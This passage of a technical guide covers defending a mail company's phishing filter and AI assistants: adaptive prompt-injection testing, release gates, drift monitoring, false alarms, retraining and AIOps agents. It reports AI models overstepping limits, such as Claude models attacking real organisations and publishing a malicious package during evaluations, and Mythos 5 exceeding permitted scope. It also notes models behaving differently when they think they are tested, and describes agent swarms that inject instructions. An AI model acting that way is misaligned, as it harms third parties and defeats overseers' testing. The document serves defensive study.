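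The study tested whether each defence could be beaten, not what resources a criminal would need. The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, so the figures don't rank the defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On one small language model, the highest attack success rate, averaged over several defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The gap evidently depends on the model, the defence and the strength of the attacker.

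Models have improved since 2025. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude resist more than 99% of the attacks taken from the GraySwan Arena, a public competition. But these attacks are reused, so they are another fixed suite.

To test the models harder, the researchers built a swarm of AI agents that work in teams. Each team starts with a strategy. Its agents try attacks, see how the target responds, share notes and look at the best attacks found so far. The target is another agent doing an ordinary task, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attackers try to make it do something unrelated, such as recording someone's vital signs. The researchers chose mostly harmless goals so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising that an action was dangerous.

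The swarm of attacking agents found successful attacks against even the most robust models, and every target resisted less as the agents became more capable. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, had very low resistance despite doing well on ordinary benchmarks. The researchers switched off the external protections around the Gemini models, so the results don't show how often these attacks would work on Google's finished products.

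A test result can therefore become outdated even if the defended model stays the same, so the mail company should record the version of the attacking program in each test report. The company may also have trouble getting a good attacking program. Kurakin and colleagues say that most developers of adaptive attackers don't release them, for fear of misuse, and that the only open-source one they could reproduce rarely succeeded even against older models. A team that relies on public tools could easily overestimate how well its model resists attack.

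### Defences outside the model

Some newer defences use ordinary code to check what the model is about to do or send and block anything that breaks a rule, so they don't depend on the model recognising an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence setups against an AI attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in the application's code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

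Zero successes in 15,000 attempts gives an upper bound of about 0.02% on the success rate, using the same calculation as for the mail filter, and the bound again applies only to attacks like those tried. Preventing leaks may also be unusually easy to do in code, since a program can search a response for a known secret, while there is no complete list of phishing messages to search for.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each action an AI agent tries to take against a set of permissions. Progent cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The test was small, with one weak model and one handmade attack, and the researchers say it doesn't establish that such defences are harder to beat.

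The mail company can use the same idea for some of its risks. For example, the mail server could block every attachment that contains a program, whatever score the filter gives the message. A phisher couldn't get around this rule by rewording the message, but could use a link instead.

### Which tests to run, and when

The NCSC recommends automated tests throughout development, a formal security review before a system goes into production, and thinking like a red team at regular intervals and whenever the team makes a key design decision. It doesn't say how long the intervals should be. For a filter that changes every week, the company might choose this schedule:

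| Test | When | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, false alarms and 500 fixed attacks | Every build | The pipeline |
| Adaptive attacks with a phisher's access | Monthly, and after a change to the model's design | An automated attacker, with an analyst reading the successes |
| Simulated poisoning | Quarterly, and after a change to how the company handles reports | Engineers, on a copy of the pipeline |
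| Attack on the whole system | Twice a year, and before a major change | A red team of people and AI agents |

Despite its weaknesses, the fixed suite should run on every build because it quickly shows when a filter has become worse at stopping known attacks. Free tools such as CleverHans and Microsoft's Counterfit can automate some of this work. Whenever the red team or a real phisher finds a new technique, the testers should add examples of it to the suite.

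Human testers still belong in pre-release testing. In the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, an automated attacker succeeded 69% of the time on a selected set of cases, while the human participants together succeeded every time. AI attackers have improved a lot since then. The human participants also worked as a crowd, so a company that hires two testers for a week shouldn't expect the same result. Red teams for AI are specialised enough that the US defence research agency DARPA has a programme, SABER, to develop one for military systems.

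An urgent release may not leave time for every test. If a new phishing campaign is getting through, the company could release a filter that has passed only the automatic tests, run the adaptive attacks afterwards, and restore the previous version if the new one does badly.

### What a certificate covers

Testing can find attacks that work but can't rule out others. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit will alter a model's answer to a particular input.

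For example, the simplified filter with two features computes z = 3 × urgency − 2 × resemblance − 0.5 and quarantines any message with z above 0. The example phishing message had a z of 1.3. If an attacker can change each feature by up to ε, they can lower z by at most 3ε + 2ε, or 5ε. Testers can therefore prove, without trying any attacks, that the message stays in quarantine as long as ε is less than 0.26.

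A neural network is too complicated for such a simple sum, so certification software has to calculate a safe bound on how far the output could move. The bound may be much too cautious, and calculating it can take a long time. Another method is to build the model so that each change can affect only a small part of it. A mail filter could work like this:

1. A fixed rule assigns every possible word to one of nine groups.
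2. Nine small classifiers each read only the words in their own group and vote on whether the message is phishing.
3. The filter quarantines the message if at least five vote for phishing.

Adding a word to a message affects only one classifier. If seven of the nine vote for phishing, an attacker has to change three votes, so adding two words cannot get the message through. Replacing a word can affect two classifiers, because it removes one word and adds another. This guarantee reduces accuracy, since each classifier receives only about a ninth of the words.

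Tests and certificates together give a range for how many attacks could succeed. Suppose the voting filter catches 700 of 1,000 phishing messages by a large enough margin to certify that adding up to two words won't get them through. Testers who add up to two words get 80 of the 1,000 through. The best possible attacker with the same limit could then get between 80 and 300 through. Stronger test attacks would raise the lower figure, and better certification would reduce the upper one.

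A certificate guarantees that small changes to a message won't change the phishing filter's answer. It doesn't cover a phisher who adds a whole paragraph or puts the message in a picture. It also doesn't show that the original answer was right, so if the filter wrongly scores a phishing message as safe, the certificate only guarantees that it will keep doing so. It doesn't protect the threshold or the model file either, and each week's new filter needs new certificates.

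In 2023 the National Academies committee wrote that certification worked only in fairly restrictive cases, tended to reduce performance and often required excessive computing. It did see progress with image classifiers, where researchers could guarantee the right answer despite any change within a patch of limited size, with little loss of accuracy. A sticker on a road sign is roughly this kind of change. Phishers aren't limited to such changes, so the mail company will probably get more from adaptive tests than from certification.

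### Gates tuned to the test set

Once a release depends on a test score, the team has a reason to improve the score by any available means. If the engineers add the 40 successful attacks to the training data and rerun the same 500, the filter will probably do much better on the test, but it may be no better against attacks it hasn't seen.

The same thing can happen without anyone training on the test set. Suppose the team tries 20 different training settings, and each produces a filter with a true success rate of 10%. Each filter has about a 2% chance of letting through 36 or fewer of the 500 attacks. If the results are independent, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one filter passes, and the team will want to release that one.

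To keep the engineers from tuning the filter to the attacks they test it on, the company can keep a second set of attacks hidden from them and run it only on the version they have chosen. The test job should report only whether the filter passed, since detailed results would let the engineers gradually tune the filter to the hidden set too. The testers should also replace some of the attacks every month.

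The National Academies committee recommends isolating the model, the test data and the testing tools. An attacker who can change the test data could remove the cases that the filter gets wrong, and one who can only read the data could learn which kinds of attack the company doesn't test for.

### Test conditions unlike operation

A filter can pass a properly run test and still fail in use because the test left something out. The National Academies committee found that researchers' benchmark datasets are inadequate for simulating attacks in operation. It also gave the example of a model trained without data from freezing weather, which won't be accurate in the cold. A mail filter tested only on English messages may likewise fail if some customers write in Spanish.

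Differences in configuration are easier to miss. If the testers use a threshold of 0.5 and the mail servers use 0.9, the measured success rate is far too low. The testers can avoid this by copying the threshold and rules from the live system and, after release, checking a sample of the test messages with a test account on a live server.

AI agents add a further difficulty because they may behave differently if they think they are being tested. Anthropic encountered this after some of its Claude models attacked real organisations during security tests. Its pre-release checks had not revealed behaviour this severe, and they had never included an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

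In September 2026 Anthropic described a simulated version of such an exercise. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The company was cautious about these figures because, before the models did any harm, their output correctly described the exercise as simulated.

### Isolating the test environment

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that the company began after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The company searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models attacked real organisations because the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

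In each of three tests, a Claude model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve secret information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had left a connection open. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

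The two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic and its partner hadn't noticed either until the review in July, although the earliest of these incidents dated from April. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

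Anthropic at first regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures. In September it concluded that the models' behavior was also to blame, because they had explained away evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. A sealed test environment would have prevented the harm whatever the models did, but a model that behaves badly in an unsealed one may also cause harm after release.

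Deliberately connecting a model to the internet during testing can be just as dangerous as doing so by accident. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests, and the model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that these actions affected real people and organisations, and that the institute no longer gives models internet access by default.

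Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside testers. Tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Beforehand, they should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise can be solved, since agents often look for other routes when it can't. In the prompt, they should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than just claim that there is no connection. A monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

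The mail company needs similar precautions, even though its filter can't take actions. Its red team writes convincing phishing messages, possibly with the help of AI agents. If the test mail server can send mail to the outside world, some of the phishing messages could reach customers. The simulated false reports from the poisoning test will also poison the next filter if they enter the real store of user reports.

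The company can give the test system separate accounts and storage, block its outgoing connections, and check the block before each test by trying to send a harmless message out. But isolation makes the test less realistic. If the real filter looks up each link's reputation online, the isolated copy can't. The testers would have to supply recorded answers and keep them up to date, because old recordings won't cover a phisher's newest website.

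## Deploying, monitoring and retraining

A filter that has passed its release gates still has to work on live mail, including messages that attackers write after the tests. The company can limit the damage from a bad filter by releasing it gradually. After that, the company has to detect attacks on the deployed filter and retrain it without weakening it.

### Releasing the filter in stages

Patel and colleagues describe an approval step before release that combines automatic tests with a manual review. Once the mail filter has this approval, the company can start with shadow running, in which the new filter scores a copy of every incoming message but the mail server acts only on the old filter's scores. If the two filters disagree on 3,000 of a day's million messages, analysts might read 200 of these and notice that the new filter would deliver fake invoices that the old one stops. Shadow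 running can reveal poisoning that the test set missed. Phishers learn nothing from it, because the new filter doesn't yet affect which messages arrive.

Next, the new filter takes over a small share of the mailboxes, say 5%. These 2,500 mailboxes receive about 500 of the day's 10,000 phishing messages. If the filter is damaged and misses 10% of phishing, 50 messages get through, compared with 1,000 if every mailbox had switched at once. Users also start to react to the filter's decisions, for example by releasing good mail from quarantine, which they can't do during shadow running.

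When the new filter takes over all the traffic, the company can keep the old one running in shadow mode for another week. Any message that only the old filter would have stopped is worth reviewing.

An attacker can get past all of this with a backdoor by not using the trigger until the filter handles all the mail, so that the earlier stages look normal. Staged release also takes time. A day of shadow running and a day on 5% of the mail use up two of the seven days before the next filter is due.

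### Rate limits, logs and rollback

At a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker who keeps rewording one message needs about 300 tries. If the mail server accepts only 20 messages a day from each new sender and delays the rest, the attacker's chance of success is about 18% a day per sender, and 300 attempts take 15 days or 15 senders. OpenSSF recommends limiting the number of queries to a model for this reason. The limit also slows down anyone collecting the filter's answers to train a copy of it. However, it delays legitimate mail too, for example when a shop moves to a new domain and writes to all its customers.

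Analysts need logs to reconstruct an attack. For each message, the mail company could record the sender, the mailbox, a hash of the text, the score, the threshold, the filter's version and any later user report. If a filter proves faulty, analysts can then list the messages it wrongly delivered and warn the people who received them. The logs need the same protection as the training data, since an intruder would want to edit them.

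The mail servers reject old version numbers. To roll back to an earlier filter, the company can have the release service sign a new release record, with a new number, that points to the old model file. Staff should practise this before they need it.

| Control | What it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Poisoning that changes many decisions | A backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared |
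| Small share of traffic | Harm to most users from a damaged filter | An attacker who waits for full release |
| Rate limits | Repeated evasion attempts, copying the model, flooding | An attacker with many senders |
| Logs | Further use of a method or account that analysts have traced | The first attack |
| Rollback | Poisoning, a backdoor or a swapped file in the new version | Evasion that also beats the old version |

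### How a drift monitor works

Drift monitors compare recent data with a reference sample. Many of them use the population stability index, which comes from credit scoring. The monitor sorts both samples into the same bins and computes:

> PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Here q is a bin's share of the reference sample, p is its share of the recent sample, and the sum runs over all the bins. If no bin's share has changed, every term is zero. The table applies the formula to the mail filter's scores on two days with a million messages each.

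| Filter's score | Reference day | Today | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 80% | 70% | 0.0134 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 15% | 20% | 0.0144 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 4% | 8% | 0.0277 |
| Above 0.5 | 1% | 2% | 0.0069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0624 |

A common rule of thumb, which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) attributes to Lewis, is that a population stability index below 0.1 indicates no substantial change and one above 0.25 indicates a substantial change. By this rule, today's index of 0.062 indicates no substantial change, even though the filter has quarantined twice as many messages as on the reference day.

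Ba (2026) points out in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these thresholds have no statistical justification, because the right threshold depends on the number of bins and the sample sizes. A calibrated test multiplies the index by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the sample sizes, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. For four bins and a 5% false-alarm rate, the limit is 7.81.

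With only 100 messages in each sample, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance about 17% of the time, but with a million in each, any value above 0.000016 is statistically significant. Today's change is certainly more than chance, but so is the change on any public holiday, so the company can't use the test to judge whether a change matters.

### Why an attack can leave the index unchanged

Suppose a phisher rewords 100 messages that the filter would have scored above 0.5, and they now score below 0.1. The top bin falls from 10,000 messages to 9,900, and the bottom bin rises from 800,000 to 800,100. The index is 0.000001, far below even the calibrated limit. If each reworded message's score drops from 0.9 to 0.05, the day's average score falls by less than 0.0001.

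The rule of thumb can also miss a much larger attack. If phishers moved 9,999 of the 10,000 messages in the top bin to the bottom one, the index would be 0.092, which still counts as "no substantial change". Moving the last message too would empty the bin and make the index infinite. The index gives little weight to rare events such as phishing.

OpenSSF recommends drift monitoring partly because it helps to detect adversarial inputs. It helps with a flood of odd messages, but not with a small, careful attack. It would take about 390 reworded messages to trigger the calibrated test, and the company would have to set its limit even higher to avoid an alarm every weekend.

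An attacker can also exploit the monitor's timing. Most monitors compare two stretches of time. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) proves that a monitor comparing each stretch with the one just before it can't detect a change that repeats at intervals of exactly that length. For example, if the mail company compares the last 24 hours with the 24 hours before, a phisher who sends 5,000 messages every night at two o'clock stands out only on the first night, because after that both stretches contain 5,000 of these messages.

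In tests on artificial data, the monitors failed almost exactly where the theory predicted. Hinder and colleagues add that such attacks may be numerically unstable, so a real attacker might struggle to keep the pattern exact. Comparing today's data with several different periods makes an attack harder still. The choice of period also affects false alarms. When the researchers looked for leaks in a water network, a monitor using one-day periods mostly flagged weekends, while one using one-week periods mainly flagged the leak.

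Drift monitoring can detect more if the company applies it to smaller groups and more informative features. Suppose one customer receives 2,000 messages a day, 40 of them from new senders. If 100 crafted messages also arrive from new senders, the share of mail from such senders rises from 2% to 6.7%, which the calibrated test easily detects. But monitoring four features for each of 500 customers means 2,000 tests a day, and a 5% false-alarm rate produces 100 false alarms. Ba suggests a standard correction that limits the proportion of false alarms among all alarms but misses weaker signals.

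### Why most alarms are false

The company could instead buy a detector that examines each message for signs that an attacker crafted it. Suppose it catches 99% of crafted messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On a day with 100 crafted messages among 1,000,000, the detector would raise 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900), so about one alarm in 100 would be real. If an analyst needs two minutes for each alarm, checking them all would take 42 analysts a full working day.

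Better detection hardly helps. A detector that caught all 100 crafted messages would raise one more true alarm. Fewer false alarms help a lot:

| Ordinary messages wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

Axelsson described this problem, the base-rate fallacy, in network intrusion detection. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) cites it as a reason many detection systems are unusable in practice. Measurements from a real security centre are worse than the invented example. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), Yang and colleagues observed between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day there, of which only 0.01% were true attacks. Another 27% were failed attempts. In 49% of cases, the rule had correctly matched an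 activity that had a legitimate business reason.

False alarms are just as bad a problem for detectors that monitor AI agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector that looks good on a standard measure because it ranks a random attack above a random harmless run 88% of the time. When 2% of runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for each true one. If only 0.1% were attacks, it would raise about 250, by calculation. The detector also flagged 39% of the harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks, but only 12% of ordinary ones. A vendor's false-alarm rate therefore means little unless the vendor says which harmless cases it used.

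### Making the alarms usable

Grouping alarms by sender is easy and can greatly reduce analysts' workload. Suppose the 100 crafted messages come from four senders, and the ordinary mail comes from about 100,000 senders with ten messages each. If the company investigates only senders with at least three alarms, it will almost certainly catch all four attackers. An ordinary sender has about a 0.011% chance of three or more false alarms, so the company will also investigate about 11 innocent senders. Analysts then have about 15 cases a day to review instead of 10,098 alarms.

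Real false alarms aren't independent. If a charity's newsletter looks odd, every copy will trigger an alarm, so the list would be longer than 15. An attacker can also avoid reaching three alarms by sending one message from each of 100 senders. The company could also group by link or wording, which would force the attacker to vary those too.

A second check also helps if it works differently from the first. For example, a program could open each flagged message's links on an isolated machine and look for a fake login page. If this confirms 95% of the true alarms and only 2% of the false ones, 94 true and 200 false alarms remain, so almost a third are real. A second classifier trained on the same messages would probably make many of the same mistakes and remove far fewer false alarms.

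*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared detection methods on simulated logs, with about 620,000 events and 52 cases to find in each run. Fixed signatures of known attacks found 73% of the cases but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. With false alarms limited to ten a day, signatures found none of the cases, while a method that combines several signals and gives rare ones more weight found 49%.

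The company can also accept false alarms if they do little harm. Delaying 10,000 suspicious messages for ten minutes annoys few people and may give the other checks time to finish. An AI agent could investigate the alarms too, though this would add risks.

Switching off noisy alarms is more dangerous, because if analysts exclude the charity from the detector, anyone who takes over its mail account can send phishing emails without triggering an alarm. *The Exclusion Ratchet* reports that such exclusions accumulate and persist, so each one should have an expiry date.

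### Monitoring language-model applications

Suppose the mail company adds a large-language-model assistant that can search and summarise a user's mail and move messages. Logging only the user's questions and the model's answers would miss most attacks, because the harmful text usually comes from elsewhere. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that developers should expect such attacks as a normal part of operation. They divide a typical application into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the final response, and propose what to record at these stages for 14 categories of threat.

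In one example, an assistant searches a mailbox, and the search tool returns an email that contains an instruction to delete a folder. A system-level log would include the tool's raw output, where the application placed it in the final prompt, and the action the assistant took next. The position matters because models are more likely to follow text near the end of a prompt. With this log, the monitor could react when a tool that should return data returns an instruction.

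The log should also identify each document the application retrieves, with its source and a hash. If one document keeps appearing in unrelated users' sessions, someone may have written it so that many different searches retrieve it. To detect text that hides its content from simple filters, Zhang and colleagues suggest counting invisible characters and comparing the raw text with a standardised version.

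This would help analysts trace an attack from its origin to its effect. However, the paper argues a position and does not test a working monitor, and the base-rate problem applies here too. Ordinary email is full of instructions ("please send me the report by Friday"), so a monitor that searches a mailbox for instructions will raise many false alarms. An alarm makes more sense when an instruction in retrieved text matches an action that the assistant then takes and the user never asked for. The logs would also contain private mail, which would give attackers a reason to steal them.

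### Retraining as a cure and an entry point

Retraining is the usual remedy for drift and known weaknesses. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update a guardrail, a small classifier that screens a larger language model's inputs and outputs. When staff confirm a new kind of attack, AI agents write about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the guardrail. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while the earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the agents wrote poor examples.

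The guardrail improved a lot on these threats. On one kind of political misinformation, for example, its F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, rose from 22 to 99 out of 100. Another system, which retrains only when its inputs look unusual, scored 19 because this misinformation looked like ordinary text and never triggered retraining. Ming and colleagues instead look for unfamiliar meaning and send a group of unusual conversations to staff once it reaches 30. The mail company could look for new phishing topics in the same way.

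But every retraining gives an attacker a chance to influence the next model. With the mail filter, the most obvious way is to submit false user reports. Evasion can also turn into poisoning with no extra work by the attacker. If a phishing message gets through and nobody reports it, an automatic rule may label it safe, and next week's filter learns from that label. The company can reduce this risk by not treating delivery as evidence that a message was safe.

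An attacker can also exploit a drift alarm that automatically starts retraining. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes poisoned data that imitates a genuine change, so that the model adapts to something the attacker invented. In Sangfor's system, a person has to confirm each new threat before retraining starts, and Ming and colleagues say they keep this step because it makes the process hard to poison. The mail company can retrain automatically every week on data that has passed its checks, but an analyst should review any extra retraining prompted by an alarm before it starts.

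### Holes that retraining reopens

A retrained filter can be better on average and still let through attacks that its predecessor stopped. Suppose testers run the same 1,000 attack messages against both filters:

| | New filter blocks | New filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter blocked | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old filter passed | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

If an old filter lets through 200 of 1,000 phishing messages and a new one lets through 180, the new filter passes a deployment check based only on the total. But it might block 80 messages that the old filter missed and let through 60 that the old filter blocked. Attackers can keep their failed messages and try them again. In this example, if a phisher resends 50 messages picked at random from the 800 that the old filter blocked, there is about a 98% chance that at least one now gets through.

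Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, were the first to show this effect for robustness to attacks. They took seven published image classifiers, all built to resist small changes to a picture, and measured what changed when one replaced another. They attacked each model with pictures altered specifically for it. Even when the new model was more robust overall, about 2% to 6% of the test images became vulnerable.

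Angioni and colleagues add a penalty to adversarial training that discourages the new model from departing from the old one's answers where the old one had resisted attack. Over the ten updates they tried to repair, the average share of newly vulnerable images fell only slightly, from 4.9% to 4.7%. An earlier method, which protects only accuracy on unaltered images, raised the share to about 16%. Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that their own method doesn't fully prevent the problem.

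Several of the same researchers later studied malware, which is closer to phishing. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) updated detectors every three months with new apps and found that up to 3% to 6% of malware evaded the updated detector even though the previous version had caught it. The table gives their averages for one type of detector on two app collections, ELSA and TESSERACT.

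| Training data for the update | ELSA: newly missed | ELSA: caught | TESSERACT: newly missed | TESSERACT: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New apps only | 3.2% | 84.0% | 2.9% | 84.9% |
| New apps, with a penalty for lost detections | 1.1% | 83.7% | 1.8% | 81.3% |
| All apps so far | 1.2% | 87.1% | 0.5% | 92.3% |

The penalty clearly reduces lost detections, but the detector catches less malware overall. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in image classification, where protecting what a model already knows may make it learn new categories less well. Keeping the old data works better than the penalty on most of these measures. Antivirus companies may have too much data to keep, since some receive hundreds of thousands of new samples a day, but the mail company could probably keep its old phishing messages.

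Discarding old attacks from the training data is risky because criminals can reuse them. *MADAR* (2025) describes a "retrograde malware attack", in which the attacker brings back old malware that a detector no longer recognises because it was updated only with new samples.

The mail company can add a gate for this, for example by requiring that the new filter let through at most ten of the attack messages that the old one blocked, and none from a campaign that has reached real customers. Sangfor's looser release rule requires an F1 score of at least 95 on the new threat and allows a drop of up to five points on any earlier one. Since the rule compares each version only with the one before, small losses could add up over many rounds, although scores on the earlier threats have stayed high so far. An average score can also hide individual attacks that work again.

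If the company urgently needs the new filter but it fails the gate, the company can run both filters and quarantine any message that either one flags. In the example, only the 120 messages that pass both would get through, but the number of harmless messages in quarantine could nearly double. A list of fingerprints of known phishing messages needs fewer resources and stops exact copies even if the filter misses them, but a phisher can evade it by changing a few words.

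### Responding to a suspected attack

Suppose in week 12 customers start to report fake invoices, which are arriving at a rate of about 2,000 a day. The drift monitor has raised no alarm. The company doesn't yet know whether this is evasion, poisoning or a break-in, but it can act before it finds out.

1. **Contain.** Staff block the senders and links, stop the weekly retraining and freeze all releases except rollbacks. They stop using reports from suspicious accounts but don't delete them. If someone may have broken in, they also revoke the credentials involved.
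2. **Roll back.** Staff run some of the invoices through the stored filters from weeks 11, 10, 9 and so on, and reinstall the most recent one that catches them. Suppose this is week 7's filter, which stops 95% of the invoices but misses 250 other phishing messages a day instead of 100. About 350 messages then get through each day, compared with 2,100. If every stored filter misses the invoices, rolling back is pointless and the company has to rely on blocking.
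3. **Preserve evidence.** Staff copy the suspect model file, its training data, the configuration and the logs to storage that the pipeline can't write to, and record their hashes. The rollback itself must not overwrite any of these, so the release service should save the replaced version automatically.
4. **Find the cause.** Analysts compare the stored versions, as described below.
5. **Clean.** Staff remove the false reports from every affected dataset, restore any altered files and revoke any credential that the attacker might still have.
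6. **Retrain.** The pipeline builds a new filter from the cleaned data, with correctly labelled examples of the invoices.
7. **Retest.** The new filter goes through all the release gates, and the testers add the invoices to the attack suite.

The company should check early on whether the law sets a deadline for reporting the incident.

A few comparisons can narrow down the cause quickly:

| What the analysts find | Likely cause |
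|---|---|
| The model file's hash doesn't match the signed one | Someone replaced the file |
| The file is correct, but the live server scores the invoices differently from an offline copy | Someone changed the server's configuration |
| Old and new filters both miss the invoices | Evasion |
| Only the newer filters miss them | Poisoning, or a hole that retraining reopened by accident |

To tell the last two possibilities apart, the team can retrain week 12's filter several times with the suspicious reports and several times without them. If only the filters trained without the reports catch the invoices, the reports almost certainly caused the failure.

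The company's 24-hour limit for deploying a cleaned filter leaves no time for a full day of shadow running and a second day on 5% of the traffic. The company could shorten each stage to a few hours and keep week 7's filter ready in case the new one does badly.

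## Using AIOps to run the system

The servers that run the mail filter can slow down or crash for reasons unrelated to attackers or the model. AIOps, the use of AI to run IT systems, helps staff find and repair these faults.

### One slowdown, step by step

At ten one morning, staff update the scoring service, the program that runs the filter's model, on three of its four servers. They leave the fourth for the afternoon. The update doesn't change the model, but the new version of the service has a bug that makes it keep a copy of every attachment in memory and never delete it.

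AIOps software begins by collecting telemetry, the data that a running system produces about itself. Metrics are regular measurements, such as memory use. Logs are records of single events, usually with some text. A trace follows one request through the system and shows how long each part took. For example, it might show that a message spent 0.02 seconds in the mail server and four seconds waiting for a score.

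Next the software looks for anomalies. A simple detector compares each metric with its usual value at that hour. If scoring normally takes 50 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 10, a reading of 120 is seven standard deviations too high. The limit has to be strict because the software makes so many comparisons. Checking 200 metrics every minute means 288,000 checks a day. If the readings followed a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations would produce about 390 false alarms a day, and a limit of four about nine. (Real readings have more extreme values, so the true numbers would be higher.)

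By 10:30 there are 60 alerts about memory, slow scores, repeated requests and a growing queue of unscored mail. The software groups alerts that occur close together in time on components that depend on each other, so staff see one incident. Grouping is harder when several things break at once. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) kept about six faults active at a time in three test applications, and between 39% and 76% of the alerts fitted more than one fault.

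The component with the most alerts often isn't the cause of the problem. The mail queue has the most alerts this morning, but it is only waiting for scores from the scoring service. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines the root cause as the earliest condition in the chain that an operator could have acted on. To find it, the software follows the dependencies back from the queue to the scoring service and checks what changed there.

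The update is the obvious possible cause, but a flood of mail could look similar. The scoring service is getting three times its usual number of requests because the mail server repeats any request that takes too long. Mail is arriving at its usual rate of about 12 messages a second, which rules out a flood, and memory use is normal on the server that still has the old version, so the update is the cause.

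The last step is to propose or carry out a repair. Restarting the servers empties their memory, which helps for perhaps half an hour, while going back to the old version removes the cause. If 12 messages arrive each second and the slowed service scores only six, 10,800 are waiting after 30 minutes. A repaired service that can score 30 a second needs another ten minutes to clear them, so the incident continues after scoring speed recovers. Afterwards the team adds a test for memory growth to its release checks.

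Some repairs would make the company less secure. The mail server could empty the queue at once by delivering the waiting messages unscored, but about 108 of them are phishing. Going back to the old version would reopen any security hole that the update closed. Neither harm shows up in the performance metrics, so staff have to build limits on such repairs into the software.

### Statistical tools and language-model agents

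Older AIOps tools do this work with statistics and narrow machine-learning models. One model scores metrics, another groups alerts, and a third ranks likely causes. Every incident goes through the same sequence, and then a person usually decides what to do. Vitui and Chen (2025), in *Empowering AIOps*, note that such models take a lot of expert work to build and often produce output without an explanation.

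An agent built on a language model chooses each step based on what it has found so far. It might read a trace, look up recent updates, and then request memory readings from the one server that staff hadn't updated. It can also use manuals and old incident reports. If it has permission, it can make the repair itself.

The older tools are still useful alongside agents. According to Zhao and colleagues, specialised models are still preferable for scoring metrics continuously, because language models bring mixed gains there at a high cost. Agents can also use older models as tools. The agent that Vitui and Chen built for Red Hat's OpenShift platform has nine tools, including an older kind of predictive model for planning capacity.

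Few of the agents in the research literature can change the systems they help run. Zhao and colleagues classified 22 systems based on language models by what each did when its developers evaluated it. Fourteen only gave advice, six could also gather evidence on their own, and two could change the system they were running.

### How well agents diagnose and repair faults

AIOpsLab, which *RIVA* (2026) describes as an open-source framework from Microsoft Research, sets up a cloud application, breaks something in it and gives an agent access to the telemetry. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 57.0% of AIOpsLab's 86 tasks. The model solved only 2 of the 13 tasks that required identifying the root cause, but 10 of the 13 that required a repair.

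An agent can evidently repair a fault without diagnosing it correctly. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems that required both a diagnosis and a repair. When the diagnosis was wrong, the repair still worked 22% to 62% of the time, depending on the agent and model. The agent sometimes matched a familiar symptom to a familiar fix and sometimes kept trying repairs until one worked.

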